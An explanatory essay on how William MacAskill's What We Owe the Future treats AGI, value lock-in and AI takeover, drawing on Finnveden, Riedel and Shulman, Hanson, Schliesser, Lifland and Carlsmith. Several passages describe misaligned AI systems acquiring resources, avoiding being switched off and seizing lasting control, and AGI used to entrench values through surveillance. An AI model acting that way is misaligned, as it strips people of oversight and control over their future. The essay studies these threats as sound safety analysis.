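# How William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future (2022) treated AI, value lock-in and AGI

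## The book's argument and where AI enters it

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the University of Oxford and a cofounder of effective altruism, a research field and social movement for finding the best ways to help others. It argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be one of today's main moral priorities. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future* (2022), MacAskill said he hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) did for animals. He wrote it for general readers but wanted academics to learn from it too, and he saw it as a complement to *The Precipice*, his colleague Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk.

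AI is one of many subjects in the book's ten chapters, along with slavery, pandemics, war, coal and the ethics of population. AI's place in the book follows from how MacAskill builds his general argument.

### Three premises

MacAskill rests his case on three claims: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. He calls these claims simple and not particularly controversial, yet thinks taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, quotes and disputes these words.

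MacAskill supports the claim that future people count with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hiker drops a shard of glass on a trail, and a child later cuts herself on it. The hiker has the same reason to pick up the glass whether the injury would happen in a week or in a century. The claim about numbers rests on arithmetic. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If the species lasts as long as a typical mammal, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive today, MacAskill told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he cofounded. If humanity survives until Earth becomes uninhabitable, or beyond that, the ratio rises into the millions or higher. Most of the book defends the remaining claim, that people now can affect that future.

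Plant objects that the premises do not establish the conclusion. He points out that philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. He is right that the argument lacks a comparison with other priorities. MacAskill did give a rough measure on the podcast, where he guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1 percent of its resources on safeguarding the long-term future and said he would be very happy with 1 percent. He kept the claim modest on purpose. He calls the view that the long term is *the* most important priority "strong longtermism", and was less willing to defend that in public.

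Plant also objects that nearly all far-future people are hypothetical, since whether they exist depends on what people do now. Many philosophers think that making people happier is good but that creating additional happy people is neutral. MacAskill rejects this view in chapter 8 and counts creating sufficiently good lives as a gain. A longtermist might pursue two aims, and the dispute affects one more than the other.

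### Lasting longer and going better

The two ways to improve the long-term future are to make civilisation last longer, by preventing extinction or permanent collapse, and to make it better for as long as it lasts. In a comment on the forum post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill wrote that the value of humanity's future equals its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Work on survival increases the duration, and work on what he calls trajectory change increases the average. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher in effective altruism, coined the term "trajectory change" in 2013 for any very long-lasting change in the value of the world. MacAskill, with Beckstead's permission, narrowed it to changes in average value.

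Someone who thinks it neutral to create happy people has little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of generations who would otherwise never live, but can still care whether the people who do come to exist live well or badly. The case for trajectory change therefore depends less on chapter 8, though it still involves population ethics. As Plant points out, almost any large policy alters who meets whom and so who is born. A better far future will therefore mostly contain different people, and the policy will not have made their own lives better than they would have been.

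### Significance, persistence and contingency

Chapter 2 introduces a framework with three factors for comparing long-run effects. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) sets it out formally. Significance is the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long the state lasts. Contingency is the share of that duration that would not have happened without the action in question. The value of the action is the product of the three.

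Suppose a reform makes the world better by 10 units a year for 1,000 years, and others would have achieved it 200 years later if the reformers had failed. The reformers can then take credit for 200 of the 1,000 years, a contingency of 0.2, so their success is worth 10 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 units. If the reform instead lasted a million years and nobody would have achieved it later, its contingency would be 1 and their success would be worth 10 million units, five thousand times as much, although the benefit per year would be the same.

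The book's examples show that a change can be persistent without being very contingent. Hunters probably wiped out the glyptodonts, armoured mammals as heavy as a small car, some 12,000 years ago. The loss is about as persistent as possible, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because if one group of hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, another group would have killed them. *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, was extremely contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

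MacAskill notes in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* that when the factors are uncertain, the expected value of their product is not the product of their expected values. Take an even chance of a state that lasts a million years with contingency 1 and a state that lasts 100 years with contingency 0.1. The action accounts for about 500,000 years in expectation, but multiplying the two averages gives only about 275,000. MacAskill did not think this mattered much for his purposes, but estimating each factor separately can understate the importance of events that would be both permanent and avoidable.

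MacAskill's longest example of people bringing about such an event on purpose is the abolition of slavery, which he argues was far from inevitable. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who called the British antislavery movement "a historical accident", though according to the *End Notes*, Brown took back the word "accident" in conversation because abolition had many causes. Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have come. If the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, he says, that would be a magnificent achievement, but its contingency over a million years would be only 0.0003. The historical evidence supports contingency over decades and perhaps centuries. For influence on the scale of the book's subtitle, "A Million-Year View", MacAskill needs something that would stop later generations from undoing this generation's changes or making the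 same changes later.

### Molten glass

MacAskill compares society to glass being blown. It is still hot and malleable today, but one day it may cool and "become much harder to change", he writes in a passage that Schliesser (2022) quotes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. The finished shape could be beautiful or deformed, or the glass could shatter first. Shattering corresponds to extinction or permanent collapse, and a deformed vessel to a very long future under bad values.

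Chapter 2 offers smaller cases of the same pattern. The United States wrote its constitution in 1787 and soon amended it many times, but James Madison had proposed its most recent amendment, ratified in 1992, back in 1789. MacAskill also points to the pace of change in the world as a whole. The world economy once took many hundreds of years to double and most recently took nineteen. Growth at that rate can last thousands of years at most, so the present is an unusual time even if humanity survives only as long as other mammal species.

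This sounds like special pleading to Plant, since people always think their own time is special, and MacAskill himself had argued in an earlier article against the idea that we live at the "hinge of history". The two positions are compatible. In the article, MacAskill denies that this is the *most* influential time ever, and in the *End Notes* he says the case that it is an enormously influential time remains very strong. Still, a fast rate of change shows only that society can be shaped now, not that it will later become fixed.

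MacAskill thinks value lock-in could come about through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and doesn't change for a very long time, perhaps ever. In the past, values changed because rulers died, empires fell and rivals took over. Software that can copy itself indefinitely might remove some of those causes. In MacAskill's framework, AGI would raise the persistence of values from centuries to millions of years. It would also raise their contingency, because whoever lost the contest over values would not get a second try.

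Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads the glass metaphor as a case for keeping the glass fluid rather than for having good people set it first, since later generations will probably understand better than this one what is valuable.

### How good will the future be?

Most writers on these subjects use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill prefers to avoid the term because it doesn't separate the length of the future from its quality, and he thinks one may matter far more than the other. How much more depends on how good the future will be if nothing goes terribly wrong, and he and Ord disagree greatly about that.

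According to MacAskill's *End Notes*, Ord thinks that if humanity avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries, it has about a fifty-fifty chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks it is good for civilisation to continue, but he puts the expected value of its continuation at less than 1 percent of the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

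On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, survival is worth about 50 on Ord's odds, if the less fortunate half of outcomes is worth little. Going from survival to the best future adds about another 50, so saving civilisation and improving it have comparable value. On MacAskill's figure, survival is worth less than 1 and the improvement more than 99. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains at most 0.01, about as much as closing one ten-thousandth of the gap to the best future. This is why he says that trajectory changes have over one hundred times the potential upside of safeguarding civilisation.

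The larger gain is only potential. It is worth pursuing only if somebody knows how to move towards it, and MacAskill concedes that it is often less clear how to make confident progress on trajectory changes. He also warns that his numbers are extraordinarily uncertain and that one could reasonably hold very different views; he and Ord agree that the question is extremely underexplored. Still, the figure explains why lock-in, and AI along with it, is a central concern of the book. If the default future is mediocre, the worst outcomes include civilisation becoming fixed in its present state, or a slightly worse one, as well as its destruction.

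MacAskill has since continued to defend this view. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They say the rule makes sense if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. But if many futures fall in between, changing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent can matter as much as avoiding catastrophe.

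### The chapters on AI

AI first appears in the introduction, where MacAskill describes how the future might go badly. It could fall to authoritarians who use surveillance and AI to lock in their ideology, "or even to AI systems that seek to gain power". In *My new book is out!*, the announcement on his website, he similarly writes that AI could bring a "perpetual dystopia", while man-made pandemics threaten oblivion.

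The main discussion is in Chapter 4, "Value Lock-In". It opens in ancient China, where Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and Mohists competed until Confucianism became the state doctrine, and then turns to AGI. MacAskill chose that term because it is widely used and easy to understand, but he did not mean to limit the argument to a single machine. Many AI systems together might have the same effect, as might AI that lacked some human abilities, such as handling physical objects.

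The chapter discusses people using AI to entrench their own values, then turns to AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals take lasting control of the future from people. The danger of takeover arises from a failure of alignment, meaning that an AI system's goals don't match what its makers intend. A misaligned system can be dangerous without being hostile. Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for a wide range of goals, and a capable enough system might do both at everyone else's expense.

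MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to group AI takeover with human extinction. Some takeovers would leave people alive, and in all of them the AI systems would carry on a civilisation of some kind. He therefore treats takeover as a trajectory change, because it affects which civilisation continues. He says he feels "clueless" about whether a society of AI systems that reason morally and stay open to changing their minds would be better or worse than a world tied to human values.

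That choice explains why Chapter 5, "Extinction", covers asteroids, engineered pathogens and war between great powers but not AI. An endnote listing further risks (supervolcanoes, gamma ray bursts, nuclear war and climate change) also omits it. MacAskill's estimate of the risk that civilisation ends this century excludes AI takeover too, which he counts separately. Other people's figures for existential risk usually include AI, so a reader comparing them with his estimate has to add the takeover risk back in.

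AI has almost the opposite role in chapter 7, "Stagnation", where MacAskill worries about a long period in which technological progress and economic growth slow or stop. He estimates that each doubling of the level of technology takes about four times as much research effort as the one before, and that the world's population, and with it the supply of researchers, will probably start to shrink later this century. A stagnant civilisation would still face dangers such as engineered pathogens but would not develop the means to escape them. AGI could do the research that a shrinking population cannot, and MacAskill remarks that if we had AGI we would not be stagnating. He also does not expect values to lock in during a stagnation without AGI, because cultures would keep changing over thousands of years until one of them restarted growth.

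In these chapters, fear of stagnation is a reason to build AGI sooner, but fear of lock-in or takeover is a reason to take longer over it. The closing chapter leaves open whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. MacAskill recommends acting now on problems where the right course seems clear, such as pandemic preparedness. As Plant notes, he puts AGI safety among the areas where people should first build up a field of research and act later. According to the *End Notes*, MacAskill's uncertainty made him favour gathering people and resources for use in decades' time over immediate work such as AI policy that would matter only if AGI came soon.

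## Whether AGI could make one set of values permanent

### China's hundred schools

Chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* begins with the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period that started around the sixth century BC, as the Zhou kings lost their authority and rival states fought over China. MacAskill describes four of its traditions. Confucians taught self-cultivation, ritual and obedience to parents and rulers. Their legal principles made it a serious crime for a son to beat his father, but not for a father to beat his son. Legalists thought people were innately selfish and relied on heavy punishments and a powerful army. Daoists considered the Confucians' fixed social norms foolhardy and preferred spontaneous action. Mohists condemned luxury and nepotism, and some of them formed armed groups to defend weaker cities.

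The Legalist state of Qin had conquered its rivals by 221 BC. It burned books and executed scholars, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later. The Confucians did not win at once. The early court of the next dynasty, the Han, mixed Daoist beliefs with Legalist policies, and one Confucian had to fight a boar in a pigpen after he insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager. MacAskill relies on the historian Liang Cai for what followed, as he explains in the *End Notes*. Emperor Wu, whom most accounts credit with making Confucianism the state doctrine, employed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Twelve reached leading positions during Emperor Xuan's twenty-five-year reign, and Confucians later projected their success back onto Wu's reign. Their philosophy remained the official one, with interruptions, until the empire ended in 1912.

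MacAskill sees the molten-glass pattern in this history, and he thinks the world is now living through "the global equivalent of the Hundred Schools of Thought" (p. 79, quoted by Schliesser). He is more cautious about other evidence that values persist. An early draft of the book used findings from "persistence studies", which trace present-day attitudes to distant historical events. After critics attacked the field's methods, MacAskill commissioned a review of some key papers and then left the findings out.

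Schliesser points out that the Hundred Schools coincided with the Warring States period, when no empire existed to enforce a single doctrine. He sees the same mix of war and intellectual variety in Renaissance Italy. In his view, anyone who fears rigid values should study the institutions that prevent empire, which MacAskill mentions on page 86 but does not use in his argument. Schliesser also doubts that values are especially fluid today, since MacAskill writes of a "single global culture". That is a fair objection to the comparison with ancient China, but it is less reassuring about lock-in, because a world that is already uniform is closer to lock-in.

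### Why earlier regimes changed

For more detail on how AI might lock in values, MacAskill refers readers to *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022). The report appeared in October 2022, two months after the book, so he presumably worked from a draft. Riedel had also written *Value lock-in notes* (2021) on the same question. MacAskill doesn't credit the report with any particular step of chapter 4. The finished report lists that chapter among earlier discussions of how likely lock-in is.

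Finnveden and colleagues explain why past governments failed to last, and why the same causes might not operate after AGI:

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | One government or coalition dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | Communist ideology shifted when Soviet and Chinese leaders died | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents |
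| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The ruling power is too far ahead for any invention to help its rivals |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or stand aside | AI systems loyal to the regime replace the soldiers |

They cite conflicting evidence on how much the ageing of rulers contributes to political change. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states, but the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, an immortal ruler who still had rivals and disloyal soldiers would gain little extra time in power.

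### What AGI would change

MacAskill starts from the fact that software can outlast the hardware it was written for. Atari's 1977 version of the game *Pong* is still available online and runs on machines that did not exist when it was released. An AGI could likewise move to new hardware whenever the old wore out, and could make exact copies of itself. Alan Turing had noticed this by 1951, when he wrote that "there would be no question of the machines dying".

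AGI might also speed up economic growth enormously, because a country could enlarge its workforce by producing more AI workers. The economist William Nordhaus found that if those workers also became more productive over time, growth would accelerate until it ran into physical limits. This result depends on how easily AI can replace other inputs to production. Fast growth matters for lock-in because a country with a small lead might soon be able to overpower all the others.

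MacAskill describes three ways people could use AGI to extend their values into the far future. They could build AGI agents that share their goals and act on their behalf. They could specify in detail the future they want and hard-code it as an AGI's goal. Or they could upload themselves, by having a computer emulate their brains, and remain in charge in person. Some people would probably want to live on this way. The king in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* seeks immortality, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a journalist in 2018 that he was pretty sure minds would be digitised in his lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson's reply, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), quotes much of this part of the chapter.

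None of this gives anyone power over other people, so MacAskill turns to how value systems have spread, including through immigration, population growth and conquest. He calls conquest the most dramatic path to a single ruling value system and says it may well be the most likely. Conquerors have often needed centuries to change what people believe. Muslim armies reached Afghanistan in the seventh century, but Islam became dominant in the main cities only around 900, and some remote regions kept their older religions until the nineteenth century. A conqueror with AGI could watch and teach its subjects far more closely. Once it had won, no competing value system would remain to displace its own.

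### How a constitution could outlast its authors

Finnveden and colleagues ask whether lasting lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but they do not assume superhuman intelligence.

The first requirement is to store values without losing anything. Writing preserves too little, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would think of a new technology. A stored mind, whether an emulated person or an AGI that had studied its makers' views at length, could answer such questions. Redundancy can protect it from hardware faults. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. Similar methods protect computation, and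 the extra hardware they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a trillion trillion only doubles it. A meteor or an earthquake would damage neighbouring copies together, so they have to be far apart.

Even with error correction, an AGI could change its goals. It must keep learning to act competently, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's goals seem to be, learning might shift them. This is the hardest part of the problem, and MacAskill illustrates a solution in a later essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his example, a dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal, then gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, which consist of AI systems and robots. The power stores copies of the AGI in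 many places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the systems now enforcing the constitution still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

Suppose that after 10,000 years the enforcers must decide whether a new kind of digital mind may vote. The original copy has no information about such minds, so somebody has to brief it, and the briefing could bias its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. If the copies agree, the enforcers can adopt their answer. If they keep disagreeing, a cautious institution could choose a tolerable compromise and prevent its AI systems from considering the question again. In the extreme case, it could ban philosophy or halt technological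 progress so that no unfamiliar questions arose.

This argument assumes that the first AGI has the goals its makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem, because human-level systems would be enough, a rough match with the makers' values might do, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods while forbidding faster rivals. If even the easier version isn't solved, they expect misaligned AI to take control, not a return to ordinary politics.

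The institution must also withstand everyone who disagrees with it. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one loyal AGI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Surveillance on that scale would therefore require much cheaper computing and a much richer world, both of which Finnveden and colleagues expect after AGI. They also think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

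In "AGI and Lock-In", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are confident that an institution could store its values and, if dominant, defend itself. They are less sure that it could align AI systems with those values and prevent drift. They think stability would be easiest to achieve for millions of years on Earth, because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years. But the precautions against drift depend on dominance, because an institution that keeps resetting its AI systems and avoids difficult ideas would be at a disadvantage if a rival were learning faster.

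### Immortality, rivals and world peace

Hanson objects that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a lot. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". He doubts that AGI systems will have a separate part that holds their values and stays fixed while the rest of the system learns.

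The plan of resetting and checking does not need such a part. It treats drift as a danger to manage, roughly as courts and auditors manage human officials, except that AI officials can be restored to an earlier state, whereas a firm cannot bring back its founder at thirty to review its strategy. Hanson's examples show that a long life is not enough, and the chapter relies too heavily on immortality. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could in practice eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to.

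Hanson argues that the only scenario in the book that could produce a permanent world ruler is "foom", in which a single AI system suddenly leaps far ahead of everyone else. He thinks this unlikely, and says MacAskill claims that slower scenarios could also produce such a ruler but doesn't show how. Finnveden and colleagues partly address this with their main scenario, in which most of the world's major powers agree to set up the institution and arm it. Such an agreement would be unprecedented, but it wouldn't require a sudden leap by one AI system.

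Schliesser argues that that agreement amounts to near world peace, which is utopian to expect while climate change strains the great powers. But the institution needs dominance, and a treaty is only one way to get it. MacAskill thinks conquest may be more likely, and the winner of a war would not need anyone's consent. Still, Hanson and Schliesser have both found the weakest part of MacAskill's argument. AGI may explain how a world government could last, but MacAskill says much less about how one would arise.

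Schliesser also denies that technology makes values uniform. Writing, for instance, hugely increased the variety of ideas, and opposing sides can use the same weapons. This is true, and AGI might well produce more variety at first. The case for lock-in requires only that the eventual winner could use AGI to stay dominant. As Schliesser says, whether there is a single winner depends on politics and institutions.

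Hanson adds that even a world ruler would meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years, so the lock-in would not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely cause of its end. A billion years would still be a thousand times as long as the "million-year view" in the book's subtitle.

### Keeping values open

MacAskill would most like to eliminate the risk of lock-in, and to do so transparently. He argues that if everyone knew that nobody could lock in their values, there would be less reason to race for AGI, skimp on safety or use military force to stay ahead (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*). If lock-in is coming anyway, he wants the prevailing values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

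A morally exploratory world would run political experiments. MacAskill's example is Shenzhen. China made it a special economic zone with its own rules, and its income per head rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019. He concedes in the *End Notes* that such zones have not, on average, grown faster than the countries around them. Free speech would help better ideas win by persuasion. Because a high birth rate does not show that a society is morally better, MacAskill also suggests international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

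The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection, a safe and stable period, perhaps many centuries long, for working out what is valuable before anyone does something irreversible such as settling other star systems. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this could be dangerous, because if today's values are partly good luck, a thousand years of further change might make them worse. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he called it "a weak force, unfortunately". A weak force needs time to work, and someone has to protect it from stronger ones such as military competition.

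MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Ord has given a similar example, a permanent commitment to avoid extinction that leaves nearly everything else open. Hanson thinks the institutions themselves are the danger, because a body that could hold back competition between nations for centuries could also impose its own values. He says MacAskill never considers that risk. Hanson accepts that unregulated competition may also make values converge eventually, but guesses that this would take much longer.

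The technical report gives Hanson some support. Finnveden and colleagues would like institutions that resist all but a few approved kinds of change, such as voting or moral reflection, and they acknowledge that building these might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular ideology. They note that a government able to prevent revolutions could still let its citizens vote it out. This example shows that the two kinds of institution differ in principle, but neither it nor the book explains how to stop one from turning into the other.

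In a later post, Schliesser writes that MacAskill and his movement are presuming to legislate for humanity without authority from the living or the unborn. MacAskill wants to preserve many values for the sake of moral progress, but Schliesser thinks real pluralism also means tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk. A religious community that believes it already has the truth may see a duty to keep exploring as one more doctrine outsiders want to force on it. Schliesser predicts political resistance, which would be a serious problem for a plan that relies on assuring everyone that nobody will win.

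### Persistent path-dependence

In his 2025 essay, MacAskill addresses readers who think that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over very long periods, with extinction as the one exception. He keeps the main mechanisms from chapter 4, which are AGI-run institutions, immortality and the concentration of power, and credits Finnveden and colleagues with the full argument for the first.

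It also adds several ways that values could be locked in. Future people will probably be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, so a dictator could design a population that sincerely supports the regime and needs no surveillance. People may also learn to alter their own beliefs, and a zealot might choose to make a faith unshakeable. Lock-in might not even need a single ruler. If defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, each power could keep what it has indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, where the first settlers might hold their share permanently. This partly answers Hanson, since values could be locked in even in a world of several rivals, but only if defenders keep their advantage, and MacAskill notes that on Earth new weapons have always ended it.

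Another addition is "lock-in escape velocity", the idea that a government secure for 10 years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. It wouldn't need perfect technology from the start, but every step would have to succeed. Getting past a million years takes 17 steps. The chance that all 17 succeed is about one in six if each has a 90 percent chance of success, and more than four in five if each has a 99 percent chance. The idea therefore works only if the regime quickly becomes more secure as it goes.

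MacAskill now finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. In some of the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change course but never do. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers any event that could have gone differently and that predictably affects how good the future is for a large part of civilisation's existence. A world dictatorship would count even though the dictator might later give up power.

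MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That would reduce the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, by only about 18 percent. In the book he had written that the character of the values governing the future "might well be determined by what happens this century", but on his newer estimate most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

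## How likely the book thought AGI and an AI takeover were

In chapter 4, MacAskill reports other people's forecasts of when AGI will be built. His own view appears in an endnote to chapter 2, and readers have to infer part of it.

### Forecasts of AGI

The most elaborate forecast comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and when developers would have that much. She based the estimate on several comparisons with biology. Under the most demanding, the "evolution anchor", training would take as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. Her best guess was a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and a 12 to 17 percent chance by 2036.

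MacAskill explains in the end notes to *What We Owe the Future* how much these figures depend on judgement. The 50 percent date is 2090 on Cotra's conservative assumptions and 2040 on her aggressive ones, and the chance by 2036 ranges from 2 to 45 percent. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires economic growth to rise about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. MacAskill thinks AGI would be enough to cause that, so he treats the two terms as roughly interchangeable.

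He also uses a survey of machine learning researchers led by Katja Grace. Of 1,634 people who had published at two major conferences in 2015, 352 replied. They gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take about 120 years to reach an even chance of automating every job. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. Tom Davidson's forecast is the lowest of the three. He relied mainly on how long AI researchers had already been trying without success, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8 percent, within a range of 1 to 18 percent.

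MacAskill gives some reasons to take early dates seriously. One analysis found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and 2021, a rate that multiplies it by about 670,000 in a decade. Experts have also underestimated how fast other technologies would improve. In 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall in the 2010s, the average was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

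### MacAskill's own probabilities

Endnote 2.22 contains most of the book's numerical estimates. They are credences, or personal probabilities, for the period up to 2100 unless the table gives a different period.

| Possibility | MacAskill's credence |
|---|---|
| Growth slows towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at about 2–4% a year | 25% |
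| A global catastrophe kills billions | 10% |
| Values lock in this century | More than 10% |
| Values lock in at some time, if civilisation lasts until then | More than 80% |
| Misaligned AI takes over | About 3% |
| Civilisation ends in some other way | 0.1–1% |
| A catastrophe returns the world to preindustrial technology | About 1% |
| Civilisation recovers from such a catastrophe | 95% or more; under 90% without easily accessible fossil fuels |

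MacAskill expected to disagree with several of these numbers by the time the book came out. He also found the phrase "misaligned with human preferences" vague, which makes the 3 percent figure harder to interpret. His figures for lock-in include scenarios in which no single set of values prevails everywhere.

He adds that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. It isn't clear whether he means this to include the risk of takeover. If he does, more than 1 of takeover's 3 percentage points must come from war scenarios, since the other ways civilisation could end add at most 1 point, for a total of at most 4 percent. This is plausible, because governments that fear losing a war have a reason to deploy AI systems before testing them properly.

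In a forum comment around the time of publication, MacAskill wrote that he, like the typical person working on existential risk, thought the large majority of it came from AI. This fits the endnote, though the book has few pages on takeover. If takeover counts as an existential risk, it makes up 75 to 97 percent of the endnote's combined risk from takeover and the end of civilisation. MacAskill also writes that he worries much more about the lock-in of bad human values than about takeover. People might use AI for that too, so AI's share could be higher still.

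MacAskill's comparison with Ord is less accurate. He says he puts the risks from AI and engineered pathogens "a bit lower" than Ord does, but Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics alone is one in thirty, more than three times MacAskill's upper limit for every cause other than AI. Part of the gap may arise because Ord includes catastrophes that people survive but never recover from.

### Which civilisation continues

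The 3 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. On page 87 of the book, MacAskill writes that the transition to advanced AI will decide "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues".

MacAskill has since made the distinction more precise. Human extinction means that no humans or descendants of humans, including uploaded minds, are left. Total extinction means that no intelligent life from Earth is left. An AI takeover could cause human extinction without total extinction, and so could a plague that killed all humans if gorillas later evolved to build cities. By these definitions, most alignment work does little to prevent total extinction and mainly improves the futures in which some civilisation survives.

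In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland accepts that an AI takeover need not kill everyone but doubts that this matters much in practice. He thinks more than 90 percent of misaligned takeovers would either cause extinction or destroy humanity's potential, which would be about as bad. He argues that an AI system could have a great many different goals, and that a world remade to serve almost any of them would be nearly worthless by human standards.

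MacAskill's uncertainty about AI civilisations does not fully resolve Lifland's concern. When MacAskill calls himself "clueless", he is talking about AI systems that reason morally and can change their minds, whereas Lifland is concerned about a system that pursues one fixed goal for ever. If most takeovers would be of that kind, the distinction between takeover and extinction is correct but makes little difference to what anyone should do.

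In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill describes a prevailing approach that treats both misaligned takeover and extinction as futures of roughly zero value. But he still thinks some takeovers would be worse than others. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a misaligned AI could have any of a wide range of goals, and that the character its developers tried to give it might affect which goals it had. He expected work on AI character to do most of its good if alignment succeeds.

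### Why MacAskill was fairly optimistic

In an August 2022 question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill explained why he was relatively hopeful about alignment. He expected AI itself, including language models, to help a lot with making AI safe. He thought societies were very wary of new technologies and that governments were happy to slow them down. He was comparatively sceptical that AGI would arrive very soon or that AI would quickly advance from human level to far beyond it, though he thought much of the risk lay in those two possibilities. He was also unconvinced by the arguments that alignment is extremely hard, but he added that he wasn't saying everything would be fine.

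These reasons depend on each other. Governments need time to respond, and researchers need a period in which AI can help them but can't yet take over. If progress is fast, public caution and AI assistance would also help much less.

Lifland shares some of the hope about AI assistance. His biggest hope is that systems that don't pursue goals of their own can automate much of the research needed to align those that do, but he is unsure how far this will go. He has less faith in public caution, citing Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who expects companies and governments to face pressure to persuade themselves that a dangerous system looks safe, and who points to the clumsy response to COVID-19.

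### Lifland's 35 percent

Lifland puts the chance of a misaligned takeover this century at 35 percent, almost twelve times MacAskill's figure. His main source is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Lifland's probability | Running product |
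|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2100, developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy it | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive | 0.75 | 0.51 |
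| High-impact failures: deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Disempowerment: people permanently lose control | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophe: the loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.35 |

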